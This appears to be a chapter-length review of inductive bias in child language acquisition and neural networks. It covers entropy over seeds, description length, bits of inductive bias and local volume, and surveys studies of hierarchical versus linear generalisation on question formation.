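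Pearl also describes a way to calculate how much data is enough, which Anne Hsu, Nick Chater and colleagues developed. They assume, as Perfors and colleagues do, that the learner prefers compact descriptions. A more complex grammar takes more bits to write down but may describe each sentence in fewer bits. If it costs A extra bits and saves B bits per relevant sentence, the learner should switch to it after about

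n = A / B

relevant sentences. A rule that costs 50 bits and saves half a bit each time pays for itself after 100 sentences.

In one set of recordings, children in professional households heard 487 utterances an hour, or about two million a year at 11 waking hours a day. If one utterance in 100,000 is relevant, a child hears about 20 relevant utterances a year and reaches the 100 it needs at the age of five. A child who knows the rule at three must then be using some bias beyond the preference for compact descriptions.

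Hsu and Chater applied this method to the contraction "wanna". English speakers can turn "Who do you want to rescue?" into "Who do you wanna rescue?" but they don't say "Who do you wanna do the rescuing?" Hsu and Chater estimated that an ideal learner would need thousands of years to discover this restriction from what children hear. People learn it in childhood, so they seem to have some bias beyond the ideal learner's. The result does not show what that extra bias is, and describing the grammar differently could change the estimate a great deal.

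Children also face ambiguous evidence when they learn number words. They mostly hear "one" and "two", and rarely higher numbers. These examples fit a system in which the meanings start again after ten, so that "twenty-two" means the same as "two". Minutes work like this, returning to zero after 59. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues built a model that assembles possible meanings from general operations, such as checking whether a set has one member. It is biased toward short definitions and ones that reuse the same parts. Given realistic examples, the model learned the meanings of "one", "two" and "three" separately before it learned the general system, as children do. The model's bias makes up for the poor stimulus, but it does not seem to be specific to language.

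Someone who thinks that children have innate knowledge specific to language needs only one case that cannot be explained without it, while an opponent has to explain every case without it. Pearl thinks that current models of phrase structure slightly support the idea of such knowledge, because some of them rely on building blocks that look linguistic. She adds that these building blocks might turn out to come from more general biases.

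The history of languages may also help explain why children agree. Pearl describes work by Simon Kirby, who modelled how a language passes from one generation to the next. When the evidence is ambiguous, children settle on whichever grammar suits their biases. As adults they speak according to that grammar, and their own children, who share those biases, easily reach it from equally ambiguous evidence. Over generations the language comes to fit its learners, so the grammar that children reach is correct partly because earlier children with the same biases reached it too.

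## How narrowing is measured

Researchers can train almost the same artificial network a hundred times to see how often the hierarchical rule emerges, which they cannot do with a child. They can also choose the network's training data, examine its weights and train it further afterwards. They have measured narrowing in several ways, which sometimes give conflicting results for the same network.

### Repeated training

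The most direct method is to train the same network many times and count what it learns. The stress tests for underspecification also compare copies, but they look for any spread between them. In this design, the researcher names the candidate solutions beforehand:

1. List the solutions the learner might plausibly reach.
2. Build training data that fit all of them.
3. Write disambiguating tests, on which the solutions give different outputs.
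4. Train the network many times, changing only the seed, and set aside any run that fails to fit the training data.
5. Group the runs by their outputs on the tests and count each group.

Suppose someone trains 50 small networks on the original five observations of the lamp with three switches, then tests each network at the settings 100 and 011. The two yes-or-no tests allow four patterns of output, and each pattern matches two of the eight rules consistent with the observations.

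| Lamp at 100 | Lamp at 011 | First rule with this pattern | Second rule with this pattern | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | A is on | A is on, and B is on or C is off | 40 |
| off | off | A and B are on | A is on, and B or C is on | 8 |
| on | on | A is on, or both B and C are on | C is on and B is on, or C is off and A is on | 2 |
| off | on | B is on, and A or C is on | at least two switches are on | 0 |

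Entropy turns these counts into a single figure for the spread. If a share p_i of the runs shows pattern i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where an empty pattern adds nothing. Here the shares are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, which gives about 0.87 bits. The figure would be 0 if every run behaved alike and 2 if the runs fell evenly into the four patterns. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of solutions, in this case about 1.8. The runs are as spread out as if they had divided evenly among 1.8 solutions.

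The last pattern's row is empty, but the pattern could still turn up in as many as 6 per cent of future runs (the usual 95 per cent upper bound). If the pattern had probability p, all 50 runs would miss it with probability (1 − p)^50, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.06. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs in which the pattern never appeared.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, applied this design to networks that turn one string of letters into another. The training set had only four examples, each with four copies of a letter on either side of a middle letter. For instance, aaaabaaaa should produce b. A network can fit these examples by outputting the middle letter, which they call the hierarchical rule because the string has a nested structure, or by outputting the fifth letter, a linear rule. The two rules give different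 outputs on shorter and longer strings, such as aabaa, where the middle letter is b and the fifth is a. They trained each kind of network with 100 seeds and counted the runs that followed a rule on every test.

All 100 convolutional networks followed the linear rule, and 69 of the 100 transformers followed the hierarchical one. The count was less informative for LSTMs without attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at any part of its input. Five runs followed the hierarchical rule on every test, none followed the linear rule, and the other 95 counted for neither. The count doesn't distinguish a run that breaks a rule on one test from a run that ignores the rule altogether.

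### Description length

Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore added a second measure, description length, which is the number of bits needed when the network's own predictions are used to encode data that follow each rule. Earlier description lengths in the debate depended on a programming language or a notation for grammars. This one depends on the learner, so a rule counts as simple if the learner predicts its outputs easily.

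The procedure involves a hypothetical sender and receiver who have identical copies of the untrained network, with the same seed. Both know all the inputs, but only the sender knows the outputs.

1. The sender transmits the outputs for the ambiguous training examples, and both sides train their copies on them.
2. The sender labels a set of further inputs according to one candidate rule.
3. The sender transmits a few of these labels, using the network's predictions as a code. A label to which the network gave probability p costs −ln p nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).
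4. Both sides retrain from the original starting weights on everything sent so far, and the sender continues with the next labels until none are left.
5. The researcher repeats the whole procedure with labels from the other rule and compares the totals.

The total cost is

L = −Σ ln p_{t−1}(y_t | x_t),

where y_t is the label sent at step t and p_{t−1} is the prediction of the network trained on everything before it. The cost of the first transmission is the same for both rules, so it drops out of the comparison. As an invented case, suppose the network gives three successive labels from one rule probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. They cost 0.69 + 0.11 + 0.01, or about 0.8 nats. If the labels from the other rule start at 0.01 and rise to 0.2 and 0.8, they cost about 6.4 nats.

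The table sets the two measures side by side for the nested strings, with costs averaged over seeds.

| Network | Runs following the hierarchical rule | Runs following the linear rule | Cost of the hierarchical rule (nats) | Cost of the linear rule (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% | 31.04 | 61.84 |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 26.32 | 57.20 |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 100% | 202.64 | 0.00 |
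| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.84 | 35.04 |

Measured by description length, the LSTMs without attention show a clear leaning, because the linear rule's description length is about twice that of the other rule. Description length also separates learners that look the same when researchers only count how many runs learn each rule. In another task, the single training example turned 40 a's into 40 b's, and at least 99 of 100 runs of each kind of LSTM learned to output as many b's as there were a's. This counting rule had a description length of 0.01 nats for LSTMs without attention and 7.84 nats for those with it.

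The drawback of this sensitivity is that a rule can have a low total either because the network already follows it after the ambiguous examples or because the network learns it quickly once the labels start to favour it. Both matter for estimating how much correction a model will need. Only the first matters for predicting the model's next output, so for that purpose it is better to look at the early labels separately.

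Both measures also depend on training settings unrelated to the rules. Kharitonov and Chaabouni used a dropout rate of 0.5. When they lowered it, learners moved towards the linear rule. They think this explains why R. Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen, who used a rate of 0.1, had found that LSTMs generalise linearly.

### Bits of inductive bias

Counting runs and encoding labels both require a list of rules, which nobody can write out for recognising photographs. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, avoid the list by grouping solutions only by how well they generalise. They take a broad class of models, consider those that fit the training data, and ask how improbable it is that one of them also does well on new data. If h is a model drawn at random from this distribution and ε is the target error rate, then

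I(ε) = −log₂ Pr(test error of h ≤ ε).

If one model in 1,024 reaches the target, the result is 10 bits, and each extra bit halves the share of models that reach it. The figure is the information a designer has to add, beyond the training data and the choice of model class, to reach the target. A low figure means that the data and the model class already provide most of the narrowing needed.

Good solutions are often too rare to count directly, so Boopathy and colleagues extrapolate:

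1. They draw models that fit the training data. For neural networks, they train a large network of nine layers many times, with different starting weights and data orders. For a broader class of smooth functions, known as a kernel space, they sample from a Gaussian process.
2. They measure each model's error on the test set.
3. They fit a curve with three adjustable parameters, a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution, to these errors.
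4. They read off how much of the curve lies below the target error.

This choice of curve has some theoretical basis. If a model's outputs depend linearly on its parameters, and the parameters that the training data leaves free follow a Gaussian distribution, then the squared test error follows a distribution from this family. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately.

| Task | Bits needed among smooth functions | Bits needed among neural networks |
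|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (new alphabets, one example per character) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

For MNIST, choosing neural networks instead of smooth functions in general saves about 2,500 bits. The saving is proportionally much smaller for Omniglot, where the learner sees each character only once. Boopathy and colleagues think this is because plain networks have no built-in tendency to compare a new character with the examples.

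These figures are uncertain because the good solutions lie far outside the sample. A value of 37.6 bits means that about one trained network in 200 billion would reach the target on MNIST. Boopathy and colleagues trained far fewer than that, so the number comes from extending a fitted curve into a region with no data points. They prove a bound on the error of their estimate, but the bound includes a term for how well the curve fits the true distribution, and that term matters most this far from the sample.

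The comparison of architectures uses each one's published error rate as ε in the formula. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, this gives 67.5 bits for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and 507.1 bits for the later DenseNet. Several simpler models get 0 bits, which means that networks drawn from the reference class already did better. A lower error rate always gives at least as many bits, so the method ranks architectures in the same order as their error rates. It adds a scale for comparing the step from smooth functions to networks with the step from one network design to another.

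*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that a single number of this kind offers no way to test rival accounts of how training produces the bias, and proposes estimating the strength of specific hypothesised penalties instead. The measure is also of limited use for predicting behaviour, because two networks with equal error rates get the same number of bits even if they fail on entirely different inputs.

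### Local volume

The fourth measure starts from one trained network. Its weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and networks at nearby points behave almost identically. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how much of the space this neighbourhood fills. They did this mainly to test the volume hypothesis, and their method avoids sampling whole networks at random, which would take an impractical number of attempts.

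A set of weights counts as part of the trained network's neighbourhood if it produces outputs close to the trained network's, usually with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01 nats, and if every set of weights on the straight line between the two does the same. The local volume is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall in this neighbourhood.

The basic estimate works by measuring distances:

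1. Pick a random direction from the trained network.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the behaviour has changed by more than the threshold.
3. Repeat for many directions and average r^n, where n is the number of weights. Multiplying by a known constant gives the volume.

The power n comes from geometry, as the area of a circle grows with r² and the volume of a ball with r³. It is also the main reason the volume is hard to estimate. In a network with a million weights, a direction that is 1 per cent longer than another contributes 1.01^1,000,000, or about 10^4,321, times as much volume. Almost all of the volume therefore lies along a few very long directions that random sampling misses. Scherlis and Belrose find that the basic estimate is almost always too small, typically by millions of orders of magnitude.

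Their remedy is importance sampling, which means looking more often where the volume is and then correcting for having done so. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P to get v = Pu. The matrix stretches directions in which the weights can change a lot without much effect, and shrinks the others by a matching amount, so that it leaves volumes unchanged. The estimate becomes

volume ≈ constant × average of r(v)^n / |v|^n,

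where r(v) is the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood in the direction of v, and dividing by |v|^n cancels the extra attention to the stretched directions. For large networks they build P from figures that the Adam optimiser keeps anyway, which record how large the gradients for each weight have been. A weight with small gradients can probably move a long way before the behaviour changes.

The full method also weights each distance by the Gaussian distribution of starting weights, because some directions never affect the outputs and would make the unweighted volume infinite. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most one in 10^m, so when two choices of P give different estimates, the larger one is almost certainly nearer the truth.

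The negative logarithm of the volume can be read as an amount of information. If a sender and a receiver both know the distribution of starting weights, the sender needs about −log₂ p bits to pick out a region of probability p. A network whose behaviour is preserved only in a tiny region contains more information, because its weights must be specified more precisely. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits.

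That comes to nearly 39 bits for each of roughly 31 million weights, more than the 32 bits it takes to store each weight as an ordinary number, so a shorter description of the network must exist. The figure is the network's length in one particular code, which uses many bits for weights that have moved far from where they started. It is probably too high even for that code, because the volume estimate tends to be too low.

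Comparisons between networks look more trustworthy than the absolute values. Local volume generally shrank as the language model and an image classifier trained, as it should if they were taking in information. Scherlis and Belrose also trained a second image classifier to fit the training images while doing badly on a separate set. This poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the normal one, even when they measured both on training images where the two behave alike.

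EleutherAI, the research group to which both belong, later got less encouraging results. Others had found that untrained networks with larger weights or more layers compute more complex functions, so these networks should have smaller local volumes if volume tracks complexity. The group did not find smaller volumes in these networks. It also trained networks on modular addition and found that two kinds with similar volumes differed in how often they learned to generalise. It concluded that a single measure of complexity is unlikely to capture a network's inductive bias. After further negative results in detecting misaligned models and unusual data points, EleutherAI said it was not planning more research on local volume.

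One reason for caution is that the method measures only the neighbourhood of one weight setting, while the prior P(f) adds up every weight setting that computes the function. For example, ten units in one layer can swap places in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways without changing the function, and each arrangement has its own neighbourhood. Two functions with equal local volumes can therefore have very different priors.

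### Probing a model that has already learned

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, study the biases of a single pretrained model by teaching it many small new tasks and observing how it generalizes from them. This method, which they call an inductive bias probe, tests whether the model adapts as if it had learned a particular world model, meaning a set of underlying states that determines what happens in the data. In the board game Othello, for example, the data are lists of moves and the state is the position on the board.

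In its simplest form the probe has five steps:

1. The researcher specifies the states.
2. The researcher gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and makes a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states.
3. A copy of the model trains on this dataset and then predicts labels for other inputs.
4. The researcher repeats this many times with new random labels.
5. For pairs of inputs, the researcher calculates how often the predictions match.

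One test problem is a counter that moves left or right along a row of five positions. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. A model that has learned to track position should give them the same label after any such fine-tuning, even if it saw only one of them. Vafa and colleagues call this respecting state. The model should also distinguish state, which means giving different labels to sequences that end in different places about as often as the random labels differ. Both scores are needed because a model that always answered 0 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

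In Othello, the pretrained models' preferred next move was legal about 90 per cent of the time. Yet a pretrained transformer scored 0.703 for respecting the board and 0.624 for distinguishing boards, while the same network without pretraining scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves had not given it a bias towards the board. The models seemed instead to group boards by their legal next moves, and predicting moves requires no finer distinction. Their predictions for two different boards were more alike when the boards allowed the same moves than when they didn't. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to draw the board, the boards they drew were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves.

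They also trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions explained over 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, but it recovered Newton's law from a model given the true state as input.

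In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace this result to details of the training rather than to transformers in general. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting representation, so neighbouring positions were at first as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly recovered which bins were close together, and a model cannot calculate gravity without accurate distances.

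Liu and colleagues used simpler data with a single planet, fed in the coordinates as continuous numbers, added noise to the input positions during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions the network received. When the network received many past positions, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, much as Kepler did, but when it received only the most recent ones, it developed internal representations of the force. The original result therefore holds for the model that Vafa and colleagues trained, but it is weak evidence about what a transformer would learn from the same orbits presented differently.

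### Why the measures can disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the measures quantify different things. Entropy is low whenever the runs agree, even on a wrong solution. The number of bits of inductive bias depends on which solution is right, so the same runs could need many more bits to reach it. But even studies that use the same measure can get different results from the same networks.

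Both entropy and local volume depend on how finely the researcher groups behaviour. The hundred copies of BERT all scored within a narrow range on ordinary sentence pairs. If any score in that range counts as the same solution, their entropy is zero. If two copies count as the same only when they answer every pair identically, then probably no two match, which would make the entropy log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, the maximum for a hundred runs. For local volume, the grouping is set by the threshold for "almost identical" behaviour. In Pythia 31M, the volume grows roughly as the threshold to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters, so making the threshold ten times as loose raises the volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude.

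The measured narrowing depends as much on the choice of tests as on the grouping. In the invented lamp example, the 40 runs in the largest group could be following either of two rules, which differ at the untested setting 101. If a third test at that setting split the 40 runs evenly, the entropy would rise from 0.87 bits to 1.67, and the effective number of solutions from 1.8 to 3.2, even though the networks had not changed.

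In *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Wilson and Frank (2023) noticed that a third rule fits the four training examples in the nested-string task. This rule outputs whichever letter occurs least often. For aabaa it gives b, as the hierarchical rule does, and the two rules agree on every string that Kharitonov and Chaabouni used as a test. Wilson and Frank added strings such as abaaa, where the middle and fifth letters are both a but the rarer letter is b. On these tests, 79 of 100 transformers followed the counting rule throughout and none followed the hierarchical one. Description length could not have distinguished the two rules on the original tests, because rules that assign the same label to every test string have the same description length.

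The number of test items can also distort the results. In another of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tasks, networks had to learn that a modifier meaning "thrice" triples the symbol after it. When trained on 36 examples of the modifier, 75 per cent of convolutional networks applied it correctly to every new symbol, but with 24 examples only 13 per cent did. Wilson and Frank point out that the first group was tested on four new symbols and the second on sixteen. If success on each symbol were independent, a network design that passed all four tests 75 per cent of the time would pass all sixteen only 32 per cent of the time (0.75^4), so the longer test alone could account for much of the drop.

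Every measure of spread covers only the random choices that the experimenters varied. The hundred copies of BERT, for example, all shared the same pretraining seed. Suppose a developer pretrains two models and fine-tunes each one 50 times. If all the copies of the first model behave one way and all the copies of the second behave another, the entropy is zero within each set and one bit across both.

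## What networks do when two grammatical rules fit the same sentences

Researchers also use Chomsky's example of question formation to study artificial networks. They train a network on English questions that fit both the hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary. They then test it on sentences where the two rules produce different questions. Six studies since 2020 have used nearly the same sentences, and several overturned the conclusions of earlier ones. All the networks started from random weights, so no earlier training on English could have given them a preference for either rule.

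### The training sentences

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) generated their sentences from a small artificial grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. The last word of each input indicates whether the network should copy the statement or turn it into a question. The training data include copying examples for all three sentence types in the table, but no questions formed from the last type.

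| Relative clause | Example | Copying | Forming a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | The newts do see my yak by the zebra | yes | yes |
| on the object | The newts do see my yak who does fly | yes | yes |
| on the subject | The newts who don't fly do see my yak | yes | no |

When the relative clause is on the object, the main clause's auxiliary comes first, so both rules give the same question. When it is on the subject, the hierarchical rule gives "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" and the linear rule gives "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" The network also learns to copy statements with a relative clause on the subject, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain a failure on the questions. Copying leaves the word order unchanged, so it doesn't show the network which auxiliary to move.

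Either rule gives a perfect score on ordinary held-back examples, so the test has networks form questions from statements with a relative clause on the subject. Most networks rarely got a whole question right, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word, which identifies the rule if the two auxiliaries differ. They left out statements with one singular and one plural auxiliary, since a network could then choose by matching the auxiliary to the subject. Nearly all the networks began their questions with one of the statement's two auxiliaries, so a score of 100 per cent means that the network follows the hierarchical rule and 0 means that it follows the linear one.

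### Recurrent networks and tree-structured networks

McCoy and colleagues began with recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. They tried three kinds of recurrent unit, the component that updates the network's running summary of the sentence after each word. They combined each with three options for attention: none, attention based on position, and attention based on both position and the words themselves. They trained every combination with 100 random seeds. The table gives the median first-word score.

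| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

None of these design choices has an obvious connection with phrase structure, yet they changed which rule the networks tended to follow. They also interacted, so attention by content did better than attention by position in simple networks but much worse in GRUs. McCoy and colleagues could explain part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs. A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while some of an LSTM's values have no limits, so it can use them to count words, which helps with a rule about word order. Limiting those values in the LSTM with attention by position raised its score from 5 to 43 per cent, and removing the limits from the matching GRU lowered its score from 78 to 54 per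 cent.

The random seed also affected the scores. Simple networks with content-based attention scored from 17 to 90 per cent, although they differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

A high score on questions could come from a peculiarity of the task, so McCoy and colleagues added a second task, in which the network changes a sentence from past to present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", because the verb agrees with the subject, "zebra". A linear rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", gives "swim". Every recurrent network in the table that passed the ordinary test on this task scored 4 per cent or less on the sentences that distinguish the rules. The GRU that had scored 78 per cent on questions scored 0, so a general preference for phrase structure does not explain its earlier score.

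Only one design did well on both tasks, scoring 99 per cent on questions and 94 per cent on tense. It combined words in the order given by the correct parse tree, a diagram of how the words group into phrases. The network could also learn a rule that wasn't hierarchical. When the researchers trained it on questions that clearly followed the linear rule, it learned that rule perfectly, so its tree structure was a soft constraint.

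The trees also had to be correct. When they grouped every sentence the same way regardless of its grammar, the scores fell to 5 and 7 per cent. An ordinary GRU given the correct grouping as brackets in its input text scored 35 per cent on questions and 0 on tense. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner may need syntactic structure in its architecture to generalise as people do, at least if it has only text. But their successful network was given the correct parse of each sentence, which is much of what a child has to work out. They suggest that children might get this information from intonation or meaning.

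McCoy and colleagues also trained one GRU on both tasks to test whether clear evidence about one part of the grammar would help with another. Tense examples that unambiguously followed the hierarchical rule raised its score on questions only from 1 to 9 per cent, and that gain disappeared when the researchers made the two tasks' sentences more alike. With those more similar sentences, unambiguous questions raised the tense score from 4 to 99 per cent. They think this happened because the question data happened to contain examples of verbs agreeing with distant subjects.

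### Transformers and the length of training

By then, transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most language technology, and they did well on grammar tests after training on large amounts of text. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) tested whether the architecture explained this success. They trained three-layer transformers on the question task with ten seeds. The median score was 0.03 per cent, with almost no variation between seeds, so the models' learning was narrowed almost completely towards the rule that English speakers reject.

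The transformers also followed the linear rule on three other tasks. One was the tense task. Another was to make a sentence negative, and for "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", they put "not" in the first clause instead of the main one. The last was to translate sentences into a logical notation. For "The boy by the king sees himself", their translations typically had the boy doing the seeing but "himself" referring to the king, the noun just before the verb. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers succeed at grammar mainly because their training sets are enormous.

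Two years later, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, got the opposite result with ordinary transformers on the same data. They trained for 300,000 steps, far beyond the point where accuracy on ordinary examples stopped improving. The average score on questions was below 40 per cent at that point but above 80 per cent by the end of training, and several seeds scored nearly perfectly. Murty and colleagues called this delayed shift structural grokking, after grokking, in which a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training set.

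Petty and Frank had used early stopping, a common and normally sensible way to save computing time by ending training once accuracy on held-back examples stops rising. In this experiment, though, the held-back examples fit both rules, so accuracy on them could not show whether the network might still switch from one rule to the other.

Depth also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained transformers of two to ten layers, with ten seeds at each depth, and counted how many runs eventually passed 80 per cent. Most runs did at intermediate depths, but very shallow and very deep networks seldom or never did. Some of the earlier failures had come from networks with one to three layers or with twelve.

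They also measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled combining words along a tree. The resemblance was strongest at the depth that generalised best. However, even the networks that failed on questions had internal trees close to the correct parses, a combination that Berwick, Chomsky and their co-authors had described in their reply to the Perfors model.

### What the network has to predict

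The two transformer studies differed in training objective as well as training length. Petty and Frank trained their networks to produce an output from an input, whereas Murty and colleagues trained theirs as language models, which predict every word from the words before it. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) noticed the difference in objective and tested its effect in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*.

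Consider the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" followed by its question. With punctuation and the word that names the task, they make a sequence of 21 items, of which the last ten are the question. Write s_i for the item in position i. A language model's loss is

−Σ log p(s_i | s_1, ..., s_{i−1}), summed over i = 1 to 21.

In the input-to-output (sequence-to-sequence) setting, the sum covers only positions 12 to 21. The network still receives the statement as input but is not penalized for failing to predict it.

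Ahuja and colleagues compared these two objectives with three others. The first kept the language model's architecture but computed the loss only on the output. The second had the network pick the right auxiliary from a list of four, and the third had it fill in auxiliaries masked in the text. They used five tasks: forming questions in English, forming questions in German, changing tense, turning active sentences into passive ones, and a simpler agreement task. For every combination of objective and task that made sense, they trained models from five random seeds.

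Only language modelling gave high scores on all five tasks. On English questions, it averaged about 75 per cent, and some seeds reached 100. The other objectives had as many training steps, so short training does not explain their failures. Changing the depth, the width and the number of attention heads did not close the gap on English questions. The next best approach used the language-model architecture with a loss on the output alone. It averaged 60 per cent at twelve layers, where three of its five seeds scored 100. On German questions and passives, that objective matched full language modelling in some settings.

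The training objective also changed the result for recurrent networks. A GRU trained as a language model generalised hierarchically on questions, while one trained to turn inputs into outputs did not. This undercuts the earlier conclusion that hierarchical generalisation on questions requires a tree-structured architecture, although Ahuja and colleagues tested the recurrent network only on that task.

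Researchers suggest that the linear rule is simpler when the network only needs to pick an auxiliary, but that phrase structure is simpler when it has to model whole sentences. A network that produces only the output can copy most of the words from the input statement. When it has to predict the statement itself, it has nothing to copy from, so it gains more from tracking which subject goes with which verb.

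### Both rules inside one network

A network that gradually changes from one rule to the other might replace the linear rule or might keep both. To find out, Ahuja and colleagues searched for subnetworks, parts of a trained network that work on their own. They gave each attention head, a component that gathers information from other words, a switch that could turn it off. They left all the weights unchanged and trained only the switches, in two ways:

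- to get disambiguating questions right, using 100 examples;
- to fit the ordinary training data while getting the disambiguating questions wrong.

Two searches of a language model after 15,000 training steps found subnetworks that followed different rules. The full network scored 30 per cent on disambiguating questions, while the first subnetwork scored 100 per cent. The second scored 0 but was still perfect on ordinary examples, exactly as the linear rule predicts. A linear subnetwork first became detectable after about 6,000 steps and a hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network scored only 5 per cent. Both remained detectable for most of the rest of training, even as the full network came to favour the hierarchical rule.

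Two checks make it unlikely that the search created the rules it found. This was a risk because 48 heads can be switched on or off in 2^48, or about 280 trillion, combinations, and the search had examples of the behaviour it was meant to find. But the same searches failed on networks with random weights. They also found no linear subnetwork after the researchers added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, even with 128 different search settings. Networks seem to keep the linear rule only while it helps them fit the training data.

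However, the two subnetworks may not coexist in every network. In networks with one attention head per layer, the searches on average found neither subnetwork, although the full networks still scored about 70 per cent. Ahuja and colleagues could not explain how those networks produced their answers.

### Comparing the grammars' posteriors

Ahuja and colleagues also tested the idea that networks learn the hierarchical rule because it belongs to a simpler account of the data. They applied the method of the Perfors model, which ranks grammars by their prior probability multiplied by how well they fit the data, to the simple agreement task. In this task, the network has to prefer "My zebra by the yaks swims" to "My zebra by the yaks swim".

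The researchers wrote one grammar based on phrase structure, in which the verb agrees with its subject, and another based on word order, in which the verb agrees with the nearest noun. Each grammar produced 180 sentence types, where a type is a sequence of categories such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The training data consisted of the 120 types that both grammars produced. A second, smaller pair of grammars shared only 12 types. For comparison, they added a grammar that only lists the training types and one that allows any category to follow any other.

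The prior halves a grammar's probability for each extra phrase category and lowers it further for each extra rule. The table gives natural logarithms, so numbers closer to zero are better and the total is the sum of prior and fit. For example, the list of 12 types gives each type a probability of 1/12, so its fit is 12 × ln(1/12), or about −30.

| Grammar | Prior (120 types) | Fit (120 types) | Total (120 types) | Prior (12 types) | Fit (12 types) | Total (12 types) |
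|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase structure | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Word order | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Anything goes | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 types, the phrase-structure grammar is about 10^99 times as probable as the word-order grammar, a difference of 229 in natural log probability. It fits the data slightly worse but has only 38 rules instead of 63. With 12 types, the data are so limited that the grammar with almost no structure is the most probable. This pattern held across 49 combinations of values for the prior's two main settings.

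If transformers favour the grammar with the best total, they should generalise hierarchically after training on the 120 types but not on the 12, and they did. Each network was trained on 50,000 sentences. In the disambiguating test, the network trained on 120 types chose the right main verb almost every time. The network trained on 12 types was right about half the time and showed no preference between the grammars at any depth from two to twelve layers. A rule that makes verbs agree with the first noun would also get every main verb right, so the researchers scored all the verbs in each sentence for the network trained on 120 types. It did much better than the 33 per cent that the first-noun rule would get.

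Correctly predicting a failure is more impressive than explaining a success afterwards, but two datasets are not many. The prediction also depends on including the anything-goes grammar, which beats the other two. Even with 12 types, phrase structure beats word order by 17, or a factor of about 24 million, so comparing only those two grammars would have predicted a hierarchical preference. The anything-goes grammar has no agreement at all, and a network that had really learned it would often choose the wrong verb on its training sentences too. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation and leave open whether transformers learn anything like these grammars internally.

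### How the copied statements affect the questions

The agreement result suggests that the variety of sentences matters as much as their number. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) returned to question formation and examined the statements that models are trained to copy, which earlier studies had treated as background. They trained six-layer language models with 50 seeds for each version of the data.

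Statements with a relative clause can be right-branching or centre-embedded. In the right-branching sentence "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the relative clause comes at the end and each auxiliary is close to its subject. In the centre-embedded sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the relative clause separates the subject from its verb. A model can predict agreement in right-branching sentences from pairs of neighbouring words, but in centre-embedded ones it has to remember the subject across the clause.

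All the questions were still ambiguous, and every network was perfect on ordinary examples. When the copying task contained only right-branching statements, or when there was no copying task, none of the 50 seeds produced a network that learned the hierarchical rule. When the task contained only centre-embedded statements, the networks strongly favoured that rule. The content of the copying task largely determined which auxiliary the networks moved, even though the task never shows which one to move. This fits the argument from the Perfors model that ordinary statements can supply evidence for phrase structure. But such statements are not enough by themselves, because Petty and Frank's transformers also copied sentences with relative clauses on the subject and still learned the linear rule.

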